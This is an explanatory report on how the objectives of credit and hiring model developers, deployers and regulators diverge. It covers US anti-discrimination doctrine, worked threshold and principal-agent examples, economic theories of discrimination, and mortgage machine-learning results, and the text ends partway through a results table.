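# How developers' and regulators' objectives diverge in high-stakes algorithmic decisions

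## Who develops, deploys and regulates high-stakes algorithms

Lenders, employers, insurers and hospitals use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan and at what price, who gets an interview, and which patient gets extra care. These decisions are high-stakes because a bad one can deprive a person of a home, a livelihood or their health. Most of the algorithms are statistical models fitted to records of past cases. The model turns a new applicant's details into a number, and the firm acts on it. Credit scoring is the longest-running example. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) notes that US lenders have relied on credit scoring for most of the roughly fifty years in which federal law has barred them from discriminating.

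In this report, the developer is the firm that builds an algorithm, and the deployer is the firm that uses it to make decisions about people. A regulator is a public body with legal power over one or both of them.

### From past records to a decision

When a woman applies to a bank for a car loan, the work behind the bank's answer began years earlier, when a developer collected other people's credit files. *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes how FICO, which produces a widely used US credit score, compares the same consumers' files at two dates 24 months apart. The earlier file supplies the model's predictive variables, and the later file shows whether each person was a good or bad payer. Only people who had some credit to repay between the two dates can be labelled good or bad, so those outside the credit system contribute nothing to the model that may later be used to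 score them.

The developer of a credit score chooses what counts as a "bad payer". In *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?*, FICO's competitor VantageScore gives the usual definition for scores built on credit-bureau data as falling 90 days or more behind on any obligation within 24 months. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described how developers built an early version of VantageScore. They drew anonymous credit files from June 2003, checked how the accounts stood in June 2005, and built a model to estimate the chance of serious delinquency. They then converted that estimate into a score, with higher numbers for lower risk.

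Suppose the woman applies and the bank obtains her score, which is 680. The bank's approval threshold (the score above which it accepts applicants) is 660, so she gets the loan. If her score were 640, the bank would refuse her or perhaps have a loan officer review her application. The developer chose what the score predicts, which is neither profit nor even late payment on this particular car loan. The bank chose the threshold, and its interest in profit affects the decision most directly through that choice.

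Scoring systems and human loan officers both rely on past experience to predict repayment, but the prediction is never certain. The Federal Reserve cautioned that even the best-rated loans might default. Whatever threshold lenders set, they will therefore approve some people who will not repay and reject some who would have. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

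A job application goes through the same stages, but the data are less precise. The developer of a screening tool gathers records of earlier applicants or employees and picks an outcome to predict, such as a manager's rating, length of stay, or whether a recruiter invited the person to interview. It then fits a model that predicts this outcome from résumés or test answers. The employer runs new applicants through the model and either sets a cut-off score or has its recruiters read only the top-ranked applications.

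Employers have no agreed measure of a good employee comparable to the 90-day definition, so the developer's choice of outcome matters a great deal. A model trained on recruiters' past choices measures how closely applicants resemble the people recruiters used to like, which may or may not have much to do with being good at the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that under civil rights law, the question for any screening device, old or new, is whether it measures what the job requires.

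Lenders and employers also see only some of their mistakes. A bank's own records show which approved borrowers defaulted but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, and an employer never sees the people it turned down do the work. A firm's accounts therefore include the losses from mistaken approvals but mostly leave out mistaken rejections.

### Who pays whom

Some large banks build and deploy their own models, but often the developer and deployer are separate firms. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) give the example of a lender that uses a third party's credit-scoring model, and point out that the European Union's AI Act places separate obligations on developers and deployers.

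Developers sell to deployers, such as lenders that pay for credit scores and employers that pay for screening software. They therefore compete on what deployers will pay for, such as fewer defaults or cheaper recruiting. The applicant usually has no contract with the developer and no say in which product the deployer buys. An applicant's interest in fair treatment affects the product only to the extent that the deployer cares about it or the law gives someone a reason to.

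According to Black and colleagues, the main US fair-lending statutes cover institutions that provide credit directly, but not the vendors of credit scores. A bank can therefore face legal trouble over a score it did not design.

People inside a deployer also want different things. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test their models for discrimination. At the regulated lenders, a compliance team typically ran or reviewed the tests and gave advice, but the business side made the final decision. One engineer explained that an executive could decide a fairer model was not worth its cost and keep the original, accepting the legal risk while staying within company policy. In practice, a firm's objective (the quantity it wants its algorithm to maximize) is whatever prevails when these groups disagree.

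### What regulators have to protect

Regulators have different jobs, and several of them may have an interest in the same model.

Anti-discrimination agencies look at how decisions affect different groups of people. In US employment, the main one is the EEOC, a five-member commission. It enforces *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The commission considers whether a hiring tool saves the employer money only when the employer offers a business reason as its defence.

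Consumer protection agencies look after the customers of a market. One such agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), is responsible for Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. According to the CFPB's page on the rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, Regulation B covers applications, standards of creditworthiness, denials, servicing and collection for both consumer and business credit. It also governs the notice a lender must give when it turns someone down.

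Bank supervisors, including the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), have two tasks that can conflict. They check that banks obey consumer and fair-lending law, and they guard "safety and soundness", which means keeping banks from taking risks that could make them fail. A lower approval threshold for loans might please an official worried about access to credit but alarm a colleague worried about defaults.

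Product-safety regulators assess whether a product will injure people. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews many medical devices, including some software, before they reach patients. The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to other fields. It requires developers of high-risk systems to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and for some systems an outside body must certify compliance. Several legal scholars whom Gillis and colleagues cite would go further and require firms to show that a model is fair before using it.

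### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Anti-discrimination law covers certain protected groups, defined by traits such as race, sex, age or disability. A disparity is any difference in outcomes between groups, such as a gap in approval rates, whatever its cause. Under US law, a disparity or the conduct behind it can be unlawful in two ways.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic or a close stand-in for it. The FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024), a chapter of its manual for bank examiners, gave the example of a lender that capped a credit card at $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and at $1,500 for older applicants. The manual did not require proof of prejudice, or of a conscious wish to discriminate beyond the difference in treatment itself, although lawyers often call this kind of discrimination intentional. With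 algorithms, the main worry is the inputs. Lenders interviewed by Black and colleagues reviewed the variables in their models one by one, looking for protected characteristics and anything that correlated closely with them.

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that applies equally to everyone can still be unlawful if it harms a protected group disproportionately and without sufficient justification. The FDIC manual's example is a lender that makes no home loans under $60,000, which shuts out minority applicants more often because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a power company whose job criteria screened out Black applicants without predicting job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

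Courts decide such claims in three steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) sets out:

1. Disparity. The person bringing the claim must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a substantial difference between groups. A bare statistical imbalance is not enough.
2. Business need. The firm must then justify the practice. In employment it has to be "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
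3. Alternative. Even if the firm succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The pass rates are 50% and 30%, so women pass at 60% of the men's rate. EEOC guidelines have long treated a ratio below 80% as a rough sign of a substantial disparity, though Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission is close to dropping those guidelines. The employer would next have to show that the tool's scores relate to job performance. If it did, the applicants could point to another model that predicts performance as well with a smaller gap in pass rates, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative.

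The employer cannot remedy this by keeping the tool and giving women a lower pass mark, because Title VII forbids different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It would need a different model or a new threshold that applies to everybody.

The test does not require equal outcomes, and it allows a firm's own aims to be considered. The FDIC manual allowed cost and profitability to count towards the justification in step two, provided the need was real and not speculative. Much of the argument over algorithms is about how hard a firm must look for an alternative in step three, and how much performance it must give up to adopt one. Federal agencies have been retreating from the whole doctrine since 2025, and the CFPB removed it from Regulation B in April 2026. It remains in the text of Title VII, however, and private claimants can still rely on it.

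### Inspecting firms or waiting for complaints

A rule's effect depends a good deal on how violations are discovered. Employment law relies mostly on complaints. Under the statute reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Title VII of The Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended*, the EEOC begins with a charge, which may come from a person who claims to have suffered discrimination or from one of the commissioners. In practice, Black and colleagues write, the agency depends almost entirely on the people affected. This works less well for automated screening than for a manager's offensive remark in an interview, because a rejected applicant sees a polite email, not the score, the threshold or how other applicants fared, and may have no reason to suspect discrimination.

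Lenders face complaints and lawsuits too, but many are also supervised, which means examiners inspect them routinely, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. Under the FDIC manual, examiners first study the bank's structure, history and loan portfolio. If they see more than minimal risk, they choose products to review and assess the bank's own controls. They then choose "focal points", each a combination of a product, a market, a decision centre, a period and the groups to compare. Where a bank uses credit scoring, the agency may call for regression analysis, a statistical method for checking whether group membership still predicts decisions after accounting for legitimate factors.

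Some evidence suggests that fair-lending regulation affects what lenders do. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law told Black and colleagues that the lender had a dedicated fair-lending team, and interviewees said examinations drove the work more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample left out smaller lenders and state regulators, and people who work in compliance have reason to think that compliance matters. Many lenders tested for disparate impact because they believed regulators expected it, even though, according to the FDIC manual, its procedures did not call for examiners to plan examinations around it. Lenders varied widely in how they tested and how seriously they looked for alternatives.

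### Different aims without bad intent

All these checks rest on the assumption that firms, left alone, would sometimes choose algorithms that regulators would not. Gillis and colleagues write that firms deploying algorithms may put profit or other private benefits first, while regulators may also care about the distribution of results, safety and market stability. For instance, a lender's most profitable scoring policy might exclude part of the population or add to the risks of the financial system. Misalignment here means the gap between the algorithm a firm would choose and the one a regulator would choose from the same options. The claim is only that the two may differ, and evidence is needed to establish how wide the gap is in a given market.

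Misalignment can arise without bad intent. The lender with the $60,000 minimum might have adopted it because a small loan costs nearly as much to process as a large one and earns less. Even if the arithmetic were sound and nobody at the bank had thought about race, the rule would still shut out the same applicants. The Supreme Court made the same point about employment tests in *Griggs*. HR-Guide's *EEO* quotes the Court's statement that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" a procedure that holds minority groups back and is unrelated to ability to do the job.

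## How a firm's objective and a regulator's objective differ

A lender sets its approval threshold based on what it earns from a good loan and loses on a bad one. A regulator that also counts other people's gains and losses will often prefer a different threshold, even if it has the same data and trusts the same model.

### The lender's threshold

Suppose a lender gains r when a borrower repays and loses c when a borrower defaults. If an applicant will repay with probability p, the lender's expected profit on the loan is

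p × r − (1 − p) × c

The lender at least breaks even on average when this is zero or more, so it lends when

p ≥ c / (r + c)

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024) write the profit from a scoring model this way in *Unpacking the Black Box*. The same expression applies to an employer if r is the return to a successful interview and c is the cost of an unsuccessful one.

Suppose the lender earns r = 10 on a repaid loan and loses c = 60 on a default, so that one default cancels the profit on six repaid loans. The lender then expects a profit only if the applicant's chance of repaying is above 60/70, or 85.7%. An applicant with an 88% chance brings an expected profit of 8.80 − 7.20 = 1.60, so the lender approves the loan. An applicant with an 80% chance brings an expected loss of 4, so the lender refuses.

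Now suppose that each default also costs other people 30, perhaps because the borrower's family has to move and relatives have to help with the debts. This is an external cost, so it does not enter the lender's profit. A regulator that includes it puts the loss from a default at 90 and wants the lender to approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 90/100, or 90%.

Suppose instead that defaults harm only the lender, while each repaid loan brings the public a benefit of 10. For instance, a borrower who can buy a car may be able to take a better job. The regulator then counts a gain of 20 on each repaid loan and prefers a threshold of 60/80, or 75%.

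| Who is counting | Gain if repaid | Loss on default | Threshold | Value of a loan at 88% | Value of a loan at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 10 | 60 | 85.7% | +1.60 | −4.00 |
| Regulator, with external cost | 10 | 90 | 90% | −2.00 | −10.00 |
| Regulator, with public benefit | 20 | 60 | 75% | +10.40 | +4.00 |

A regulator can therefore want more or fewer loans than the lender. The two can also agree by coincidence, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If a repaid loan brought the public 10 and a default cost the public 60, the regulator would count a gain of 20 and a loss of 120, and get the same 85.7% threshold as the lender.

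A lender that had to pay the external cost of 30 would move to 90% voluntarily. This is the usual economic argument for fines and damages, although limited liability (a cap on what a firm can lose) weakens it for very large harms.

### The regulator as principal and the firm as agent

Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose aims are different. Blattner and colleagues treat the regulation of algorithms as a problem of this kind. The firm is the agent, since it has the technology to build the model. It chooses a prediction function f, which turns a person's recorded details x into a score f(x). The outcome that the score should predict is y, for example 1 for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who defaults. The firm picks the function with the highest value of

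U_A(f) = E[u(f(x), y)]

where u is the firm's gain from scoring one person and E stands for the average over everybody the model scores. The regulator, as principal, judges the same function by its own measure, U_P(f). If one function comes top on both measures, the regulator can leave the firm alone. If not, there is misalignment.

The regulator moves first and rules out some functions. The firm then studies its training data and chooses the function it prefers from those that remain. This setup follows work on delegation dating back to the economist Bengt Holmström in 1984, in which the principal can restrict the agent's choices but cannot pay it to choose differently. Tighter restrictions bring the firm's choice closer to what the regulator wants but let the firm use less of its knowledge. Blattner and colleagues add that the regulator may be unable to fully understand a complex model,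 and may have to judge it by an explainer, a simple summary such as the model's dependence on a few variables.

The principal need not be a public body. In one of their examples, it is a company whose manager screens job applicants, and in another, it is a hospital that buys a tool from a vendor. The hospital has no legal power over the vendor, but like a regulator, it relies on a developer whose priorities differ from its own.

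### Three sources of misalignment

Blattner and colleagues give three reasons why U_P and U_A may differ. One is a concern about disparity. In their hiring example, the manager wants scores that predict performance, while the company also dislikes a gap between the average scores of men (g = 1) and women (g = 0):

U_P(f) = E[u(f(x), y)] − λ × (E[f(x) | g = 1] − E[f(x) | g = 0])

The vertical bar means "among people with", so the expression in brackets is men's average score minus women's. λ (lambda) sets how much predictive performance the company would give up to narrow the gap. When λ = 0, the company agrees with the manager.

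The penalty is a simplification. Because it is linear, it turns into a reward once women's average passes men's. Blattner and colleagues note that one could square the gap instead, which would weigh large differences more heavily. They chose the linear form because it fits easily into the rest of their theory and corresponds to a rule that caps the gap at some level.

A regulator may also care more than the firm about how a model performs in a recession. The lender averages its profit over good and bad economic conditions, while the regulator in this example looks only at the bad ones:

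U_P(f) = E[u(f(x), y) | s = low]

Here s is the state of the economy, which nobody knows when the lender makes the loan. Suppose an applicant would repay with probability 90% in normal times and 70% in a recession, and a recession has a 10% chance. The average is 88%, so the lender with the 85.7% threshold approves. A regulator focused on the recession would use 70% and refuse. The formula is an extreme case, but a regulator that weighted the two states equally would use 80% and also refuse.

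A firm and its regulator may even disagree about whether a variable should count for or against an applicant. Blattner and colleagues imagine that having a home-equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against their house, is associated with better repayment in good times and worse repayment in bad times. The lender would score it by its average effect, but the regulator would count it only against the applicant.

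This kind of misalignment can come and go with the economy. Gillis and colleagues construct an example in which a lender can choose a risky policy, which extends credit to many people, or a conservative one:

| Policy | Lender's profit, good times | Lender's profit, bad times | Regulator's payoff, good times | Regulator's payoff, bad times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

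The lender earns more from the risky policy in all conditions. The regulator prefers that policy in good times, when more people get credit, but not in bad times, when the weakest borrowers cannot repay. Three times out of four, the lender's data indicate a two-thirds chance of good times. The regulator's expected payoff is then 3 from the risky policy and 2 from the conservative one, so both sides prefer the risky policy. They disagree only in the remaining quarter of cases, when the data show that bad times are certain. An unregulated lender always chooses the risky policy, which gives the regulator an average payoff of 2. If the lender switched to the conservative policy whenever bad times were certain, the regulator's average payoff would rise to 2.75, and the lender's average profit would fall only from 4 to 3.75.

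Finally, the two sides may have different people in mind. A vendor tunes a medical screening tool on its own sample of patients, while the hospital that buys it cares about the patients it treats:

U_A(f) = E[u(f(x), y) | d = vendor]

U_P(f) = E[u(f(x), y) | d = hospital]

The letter d marks which population a patient comes from. Blattner and colleagues assume that patients with the same recorded details have the same risk of disease in both populations, and that the populations differ only in how common each kind of patient is.

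### A dislike of disparity as a shift in scores

An objective about groups seems hard to compare with one about predicting individual outcomes. Proposition 2 in Blattner and colleagues' paper makes the comparison possible. It assumes that the firm simply wants accurate scores, in the sense of the smallest average squared error. Let f*(x) be the most accurate prediction for people with details x, let g(x) be the share of those people who belong to the majority, and let ḡ be the majority's share of all applicants. A regulator with a dislike of disparity λ would then like the score to be

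f*(x) − λ / (2ḡ(1 − ḡ)) × (g(x) − ḡ)

The gap between the two groups' average scores equals the average of f(x) × (g(x) − ḡ), divided by ḡ(1 − ḡ). Raising the scores of people whose details are more common in the minority therefore narrows the gap, in proportion to how far g(x) lies below ḡ. But moving a score away from f*(x) adds a squared error, which is tiny for a small move but grows quickly, so the regulator wants to move the score only until a further step would add as much error as it removes in penalty. That happens when twice the distance moved equals λ × (ḡ − g(x)) / (ḡ(1 − ḡ)), and halving this gives the formula.

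Suppose the majority makes up 80% of applicants and λ is 0.032. The multiplier is then 0.032 / (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.1. If only half of the people similar to an applicant belong to the majority, the shift for that applicant is −0.1 × (0.5 − 0.8) = +0.03. If 95% do, the shift is −0.1 × (0.95 − 0.8) = −0.015.

Under the regulator's preferred scores, an applicant from the first set with an 84% chance of repaying would be scored at 87%, above the lender's threshold of 85.7%, and get the loan. An applicant from the second set with an 86.5% chance would be scored at 85% and be refused. The shifts average zero across all applicants. The proposition concerns scores, but Blattner and colleagues expect similar results for yes-or-no decisions, where only cases near the threshold matter.

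The effect of the shift depends on how well the details predict group membership. If they don't predict it at all, g(x) is 0.8 for everyone and no score changes. If they predict it perfectly, every majority member's score falls by 0.02 and every minority member's score rises by 0.08, which narrows the gap by 0.10.

The formula describes the scores a regulator would like to see, but not how a firm may lawfully produce them. A lender that estimated each applicant's race and adjusted scores accordingly would risk a disparate treatment claim.

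*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) reaches a related result for a planner who fills a fixed number of places and gives extra weight to good outcomes for a disadvantaged group. This planner would build the same predictive model as one who cared only about total output, but would set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. For example, if the planner multiplied that group's outcomes by 1.05 and the threshold for everyone else were 84%, the group's threshold would be 80%. Adding points to people's scores has the same effect on a decision as lowering their threshold, so this result fits well with Proposition 2. It also suggests that a firm and a regulator can disagree about whom to accept and still want the same predictions.

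That conclusion holds only if the firm and the regulator agree on what the model should predict, as Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a health-care tool whose predictions produced large racial disparities among patients. Its model predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than the patient's health, because cost matters to the provider. A regulator interested in health would want a different model from the start.

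A penalty on gaps also may not capture what regulators care about. A lender can close an approval gap by refusing creditworthy people in the majority, which does nothing for the minority. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) compares two ways of defining a fair algorithm. One picks the most accurate algorithm that satisfies a statistical fairness constraint, and the other adds up the welfare of people in different groups. The paper shows that the two can be fundamentally opposed. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Gans, 2024) describes cases in which a rule requiring equal error rates forces a firm to use an algorithm that makes more mistakes about both groups than another available one. An official who wants to help disadvantaged applicants might therefore reject the algorithm that a large λ would select.

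### When a different population causes conflict

Blattner and colleagues prove that the mismatch between vendor and hospital causes no misalignment if the model is flexible enough. This is because a fully flexible model makes a separate prediction for every kind of patient. The best prediction for one kind does not depend on how many patients of other kinds there are, so the vendor doesn't need to sacrifice accuracy for one group to gain it for another.

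Suppose that 30% of patients with both high blood pressure and a heart condition will develop a certain disease, compared with 10% of those with high blood pressure alone. Among patients with high blood pressure, one in ten has the heart condition in the vendor's sample, while half do at the hospital. A flexible model predicts 30% for patients with the condition and 10% for the others, which satisfies both the vendor and the hospital.

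Now suppose a rule bars the vendor from using information about heart conditions, so the model has to give all these patients the same number. The most accurate number is 12% for the vendor's sample but 20% for the hospital's patients. If the hospital tests everyone above 15%, it will test none of these patients if it uses the vendor's model, but all of them if it uses a model tuned to its own population. A regulator that bans variables to keep models simple can thus create a conflict that did not exist before.

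Scarce data can have a similar effect. If the vendor has records of only 20 patients with the heart condition, it should expect six of them to have the disease but could easily see three or nine. Developers guard against this by pulling estimates for rare kinds of patient towards the average. How far to pull them depends on which patients' estimates matter most, and a vendor with few such patients in its sample may accept errors that the hospital would not.

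The proof also requires every kind of patient at the hospital to appear in the vendor's population. Credit scoring often fails to meet this condition because its training data leave out people outside the credit system. A more flexible model doesn't help, because it has no data on those people to fit.

### When profit and public aims coincide

The firm's and the regulator's objectives differ in the examples so far, but there is a respectable argument that pursuing profit works against discrimination. Its best-known version comes from the economist Gary Becker. In Becker's account, as summarised in Sandra Black's *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (1999), employers with a "taste for discrimination" give up profits to hire the kind of worker they prefer. Becker predicted in 1957 that competition would drive such discrimination out of the market in the long run.

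In a simple example, every worker produces goods worth 100 a day, but women earn 80 and men earn 95 because many employers dislike hiring women. An employer who hires only men makes 5 a day on each worker, while an unprejudiced rival who hires women makes 20. The rival can expand, and as other firms copy it, their competition for women pushes women's wages up towards 100. An Open University account of the theory adds that the extra output lowers the product's price until the prejudiced firm can no longer cover its costs.

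The same logic applies to loans. With the gain of 10 and loss of 60 used above, a lender that turns away minority applicants with a 90% chance of repaying gives up an expected profit of 3 on each, which any other lender can earn. A model fitted to repayment records and used with a single threshold would not turn them away. But a model loses this advantage when it learns from prejudiced recruiters' past choices instead of from results.

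Greater accuracy can also benefit both the firm and the regulator. Gans argues that accurate predictions help decision-makers find qualified candidates from disadvantaged groups whom they would otherwise overlook. Suppose 100 applicants have such short credit records that a lender can only assign each of them the group's average repayment rate of 80%, and it refuses them all. New data then let it distinguish 50 applicants with a 95% chance of repaying from 50 with a 65% chance. The lender approves the first 50 and earns 6.50 on each. A regulator would also favor this result, whether its preferred threshold was 75% or 90%.

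The gain is not guaranteed, however. Suppose the lender approves 100 applicants, each with an 88% chance of repaying. If new data divide them into 50 with a 96% chance and 50 with an 80% chance, the lender rejects the second group, and its expected profit rises from 160 to 360. A regulator that saw a public benefit of 10 in each repaid loan would still want to approve everyone, so the two would now disagree about the second group, although they agreed before the data improved.

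In the encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker wrote that discrimination existed and at times even flourished in competitive economies, although market pressures often softened the effects of prejudice. He gave the position of Black Americans as a clear example of such discrimination. Members of a small minority can avoid any loss if there are enough unprejudiced employers to hire them all. When the minority is large, some must work for prejudiced employers, who will take them only at a lower wage.

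Becker also defined market discrimination narrowly, as earning less than one's productivity warrants. He estimated that perhaps more than half of the shortfall in Black Americans' earnings came from disadvantages people had before they entered the market, above all worse schooling. Competition does not remove that part of the shortfall, and a regulator concerned with the distribution of results may care about it a good deal.

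### Statistical discrimination

*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys models in which profit-maximizing employers treat groups differently even without prejudice. The employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they use a visible trait such as sex or race as a clue. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

In a model based on work by Edmund Phelps in 1972, an applicant's true productivity is q, and the employer sees only a test score θ, which equals q plus a random error. The employer's best estimate is a weighted average of the score and the average productivity μ of the applicant's group:

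E(q | θ) = σ² / (σ² + σε²) × θ + σε² / (σ² + σε²) × μ

Here σ² measures how much productivity varies within the group, and σε² measures how much random error the test contains. The noisier the test, the more weight the employer puts on the group average.

Suppose an employer gives equal weight to an applicant's score and the average score of the applicant's group. Two applicants each score 80, but one's group averages 70 and the other's averages 60. The employer's estimates are then 75 and 70, so the applicant from the lower-scoring group is rated lower despite having the same score.

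Inequality can arise even when two groups are equally productive. Suppose both average 60, but a test is noisier for one group, so an employer gives its scores a weight of one quarter, compared with one half for the other group, and puts the remaining weight on the average. An applicant who scores 80 is then estimated at 70 in the well-measured group and 65 in the other. For a score of 40, the estimates are 50 and 55. The average estimate is the same for both groups, but an employer with few vacancies hires from the top, where the well-measured group dominates. Fang and Moro report a result by Cornell and Welch that the probability of this group filling every place approaches one as the number of applicants per place grows. In lending, a short credit record has the same effect as a noisy test.

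An employer that used a group's average to make predictions about its individual members would not lose profit by doing so. A competitor that ignored the information would predict less accurately and earn less, so competition encourages the practice. US law still forbids it as disparate treatment. A firm that obeys the law may still find other variables that carry some of the same information.

In 1973, Kenneth Arrow described how employers' beliefs can create differences between groups that start out identical. Suppose a skilled worker is worth 100 to a firm, and testing an applicant for the skill costs 10. If half of a group has the skill, the firm must test an average of two people to find one skilled worker, at a cost of 20, and competition between firms pushes the wage for the group's skilled members to about 80. If only a fifth has it, the firm must test an average of five people, and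 the wage is about 50. Fewer people train for a wage of 50, so the share with the skill stays low, as employers believed it would be. No single firm can profitably change this on its own. A model trained on the resulting records would confirm the employers' belief, and a regulator that judged the model by accuracy alone would find nothing wrong.

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) criticizes most definitions of algorithmic fairness for treating bias as a departure from profit maximization. In one of his examples, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will add most to profits. It passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to look after elderly relatives, which might limit their work outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximizes profits, as the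 company intended. Kasy recommends that policymakers instead judge such decisions by how they change the welfare of the people affected, giving more weight to those who are worse off. A firm could fully meet the profit-based definition and still be far from meeting Kasy's objective.

### Prices for people who do not shop around

Becker's argument assumes that a rival can win over the people another firm treats badly. According to the Open University account, discrimination of Becker's kind can persist only where something limits competition. One such limit is market power, the ability to charge more than the competitive price without losing all one's customers. Market power also gives a firm with no prejudice a reason to treat similar people differently.

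Suppose two borrowers are equally likely to repay, and a loan to either costs the lender 5% a year, including the risk of default. One compares several offers and will reject any rate above 6%. The other will accept 9% from the first lender that approves the loan. A lender that can predict who compares offers will charge the first borrower 6% and the second 9%. A rival would lend to the second borrower at 7%, but that borrower doesn't apply there. If members of a protected group compare fewer offers on average, perhaps because fewer lenders operate where they live, they will pay more for reasons unrelated to their risk.

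For the lender, the extra 3 percentage points are profit. A regulator may see them as merely a transfer from the borrower, and perhaps as an unlawful disparity. Gillis and colleagues observe that research on personalized pricing has mostly focused on which data firms may use. They suggest that regulators could instead let firms keep broad access to data and regulate the pricing model.

### Equally profitable models

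A firm may also have no financial reason to prefer the fairer of two models. Suppose a lender could use either of two models that each earn it 500,000 a year. The first produces a gap of 6 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and the second a gap of 2. In the notation of Blattner and colleagues, U_A is the same for both models, but a regulator with any λ above zero strictly prefers the second, other things being equal. This situation may not be rare, since developers can often build many models of nearly equal accuracy. Gans describes conditions under which the fairest available algorithm loses no accuracy, and notes that adding a new variable can sometimes improve both accuracy and fairness.

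The lender has nothing against the second model but no reason to look for it. If its staff happen to build the first model, they will probably stop there. If finding the second would take 20,000 worth of their time, looking for it would reduce profit.

Becker noticed something similar in labour markets. He argued that where minimum-wage or equal-pay rules keep a minority's wages from falling, an employer loses nothing by refusing to hire members of that minority, so prejudiced employers discriminate more. An indifferent employer would at least be easy to persuade. An expected penalty of a little over 20,000 would be enough to make the lender search for the second model, whereas a lender with a threshold of 85.7% loses an average of 4 on each applicant at 80% whom it accepts to satisfy a regulator.

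## Credit models: effects on approvals and prices

US mortgage lenders refuse Black applicants more often than White ones, even after researchers account for other differences in the applications. *The role of race in mortgage application denials*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, estimates gaps with White applicants of 2.9 percentage points for Black applicants, 2.2 for Asian applicants and 1.5 for Latino applicants. These gaps are large relative to the overall refusal rate in the sample, which was 3.8%.

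A gap between groups in loan approvals or prices may come from a lender's pursuit of profit, thin credit records or a prejudiced loan officer. A regulator cannot identify the cause from the gap alone, and each cause would need a different remedy. Approvals and prices also need separate analysis, because changing the model can narrow the gap in one and widen it in the other.

### Machine learning in US mortgages

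*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) compared how two kinds of model would have rated the borrowers on 9.4 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. One was a logit model, the traditional statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. The other was a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and can pick up characteristics that matter only in combination. Both predicted whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within three years. In the main comparison, neither model used the borrower's race.

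The researchers fitted the models to 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The random forest explained about 14% more of the variation in default than the logit model did. Both explained little of it (roughly 3%) because few of these borrowers defaulted.

Better predictions help some borrowers and hurt others. If the older model gives each of 100 borrowers a 2% chance of default, a more flexible one might give 60 of them a 1% chance and the other 40 a 3.5% chance. In the mortgage data, about 65% of White and Asian borrowers looked safer under the random forest, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to Fuster and colleagues' summary of the published paper.

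One possible reason is that the random forest inferred race from borrowers' other characteristics, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Suppose one group has a higher default rate and more very high and very low values of some other characteristic. A linear model cannot use that characteristic to tell the groups apart, but a flexible model can raise the predicted risk at both extremes. Another possible reason, unrelated to race as such, is that risk rises much faster at low incomes than a linear model would predict, and one group has more people with low incomes.

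To separate these explanations, the researchers first added race to the logit model and then switched to the random forest. The switch still accounted for about 92% of the total improvement on two measures of accuracy and 69% on a third. The random forest also predicted race from the other variables better than the logit model did, so some triangulation was possible, but most of the improvement came from flexibility. An examiner who searched the model's inputs for stand-ins for race would probably miss most of the effect.

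Fuster and colleagues then simulated a market in which lenders compete until each loan only breaks even. The lender charges the interest rate R at which

[(1 − P) × (1 + R) × L + P × K] / (1 + ρ) = L

L is the size of the loan, P is the chance of default, K is what the lender recovers after a default, and ρ (rho) is the lender's cost of funds. With a loan of 100, a recovery of 70 and a funding cost of 4%, a borrower with a 2% chance of default pays 4.69%. If a new model splits such borrowers as in the example above, the safer ones pay 4.34% and the riskier ones 5.23%. A higher rate also makes default more likely, so lenders refuse some applicants because they cannot break even on them at any rate.

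The simulation gave these results. The spread is a borrower's interest rate minus the average rate at the time, in percentage points.

| Group | Approved, logit | Approved, random forest | Average spread, logit | Average spread, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
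| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

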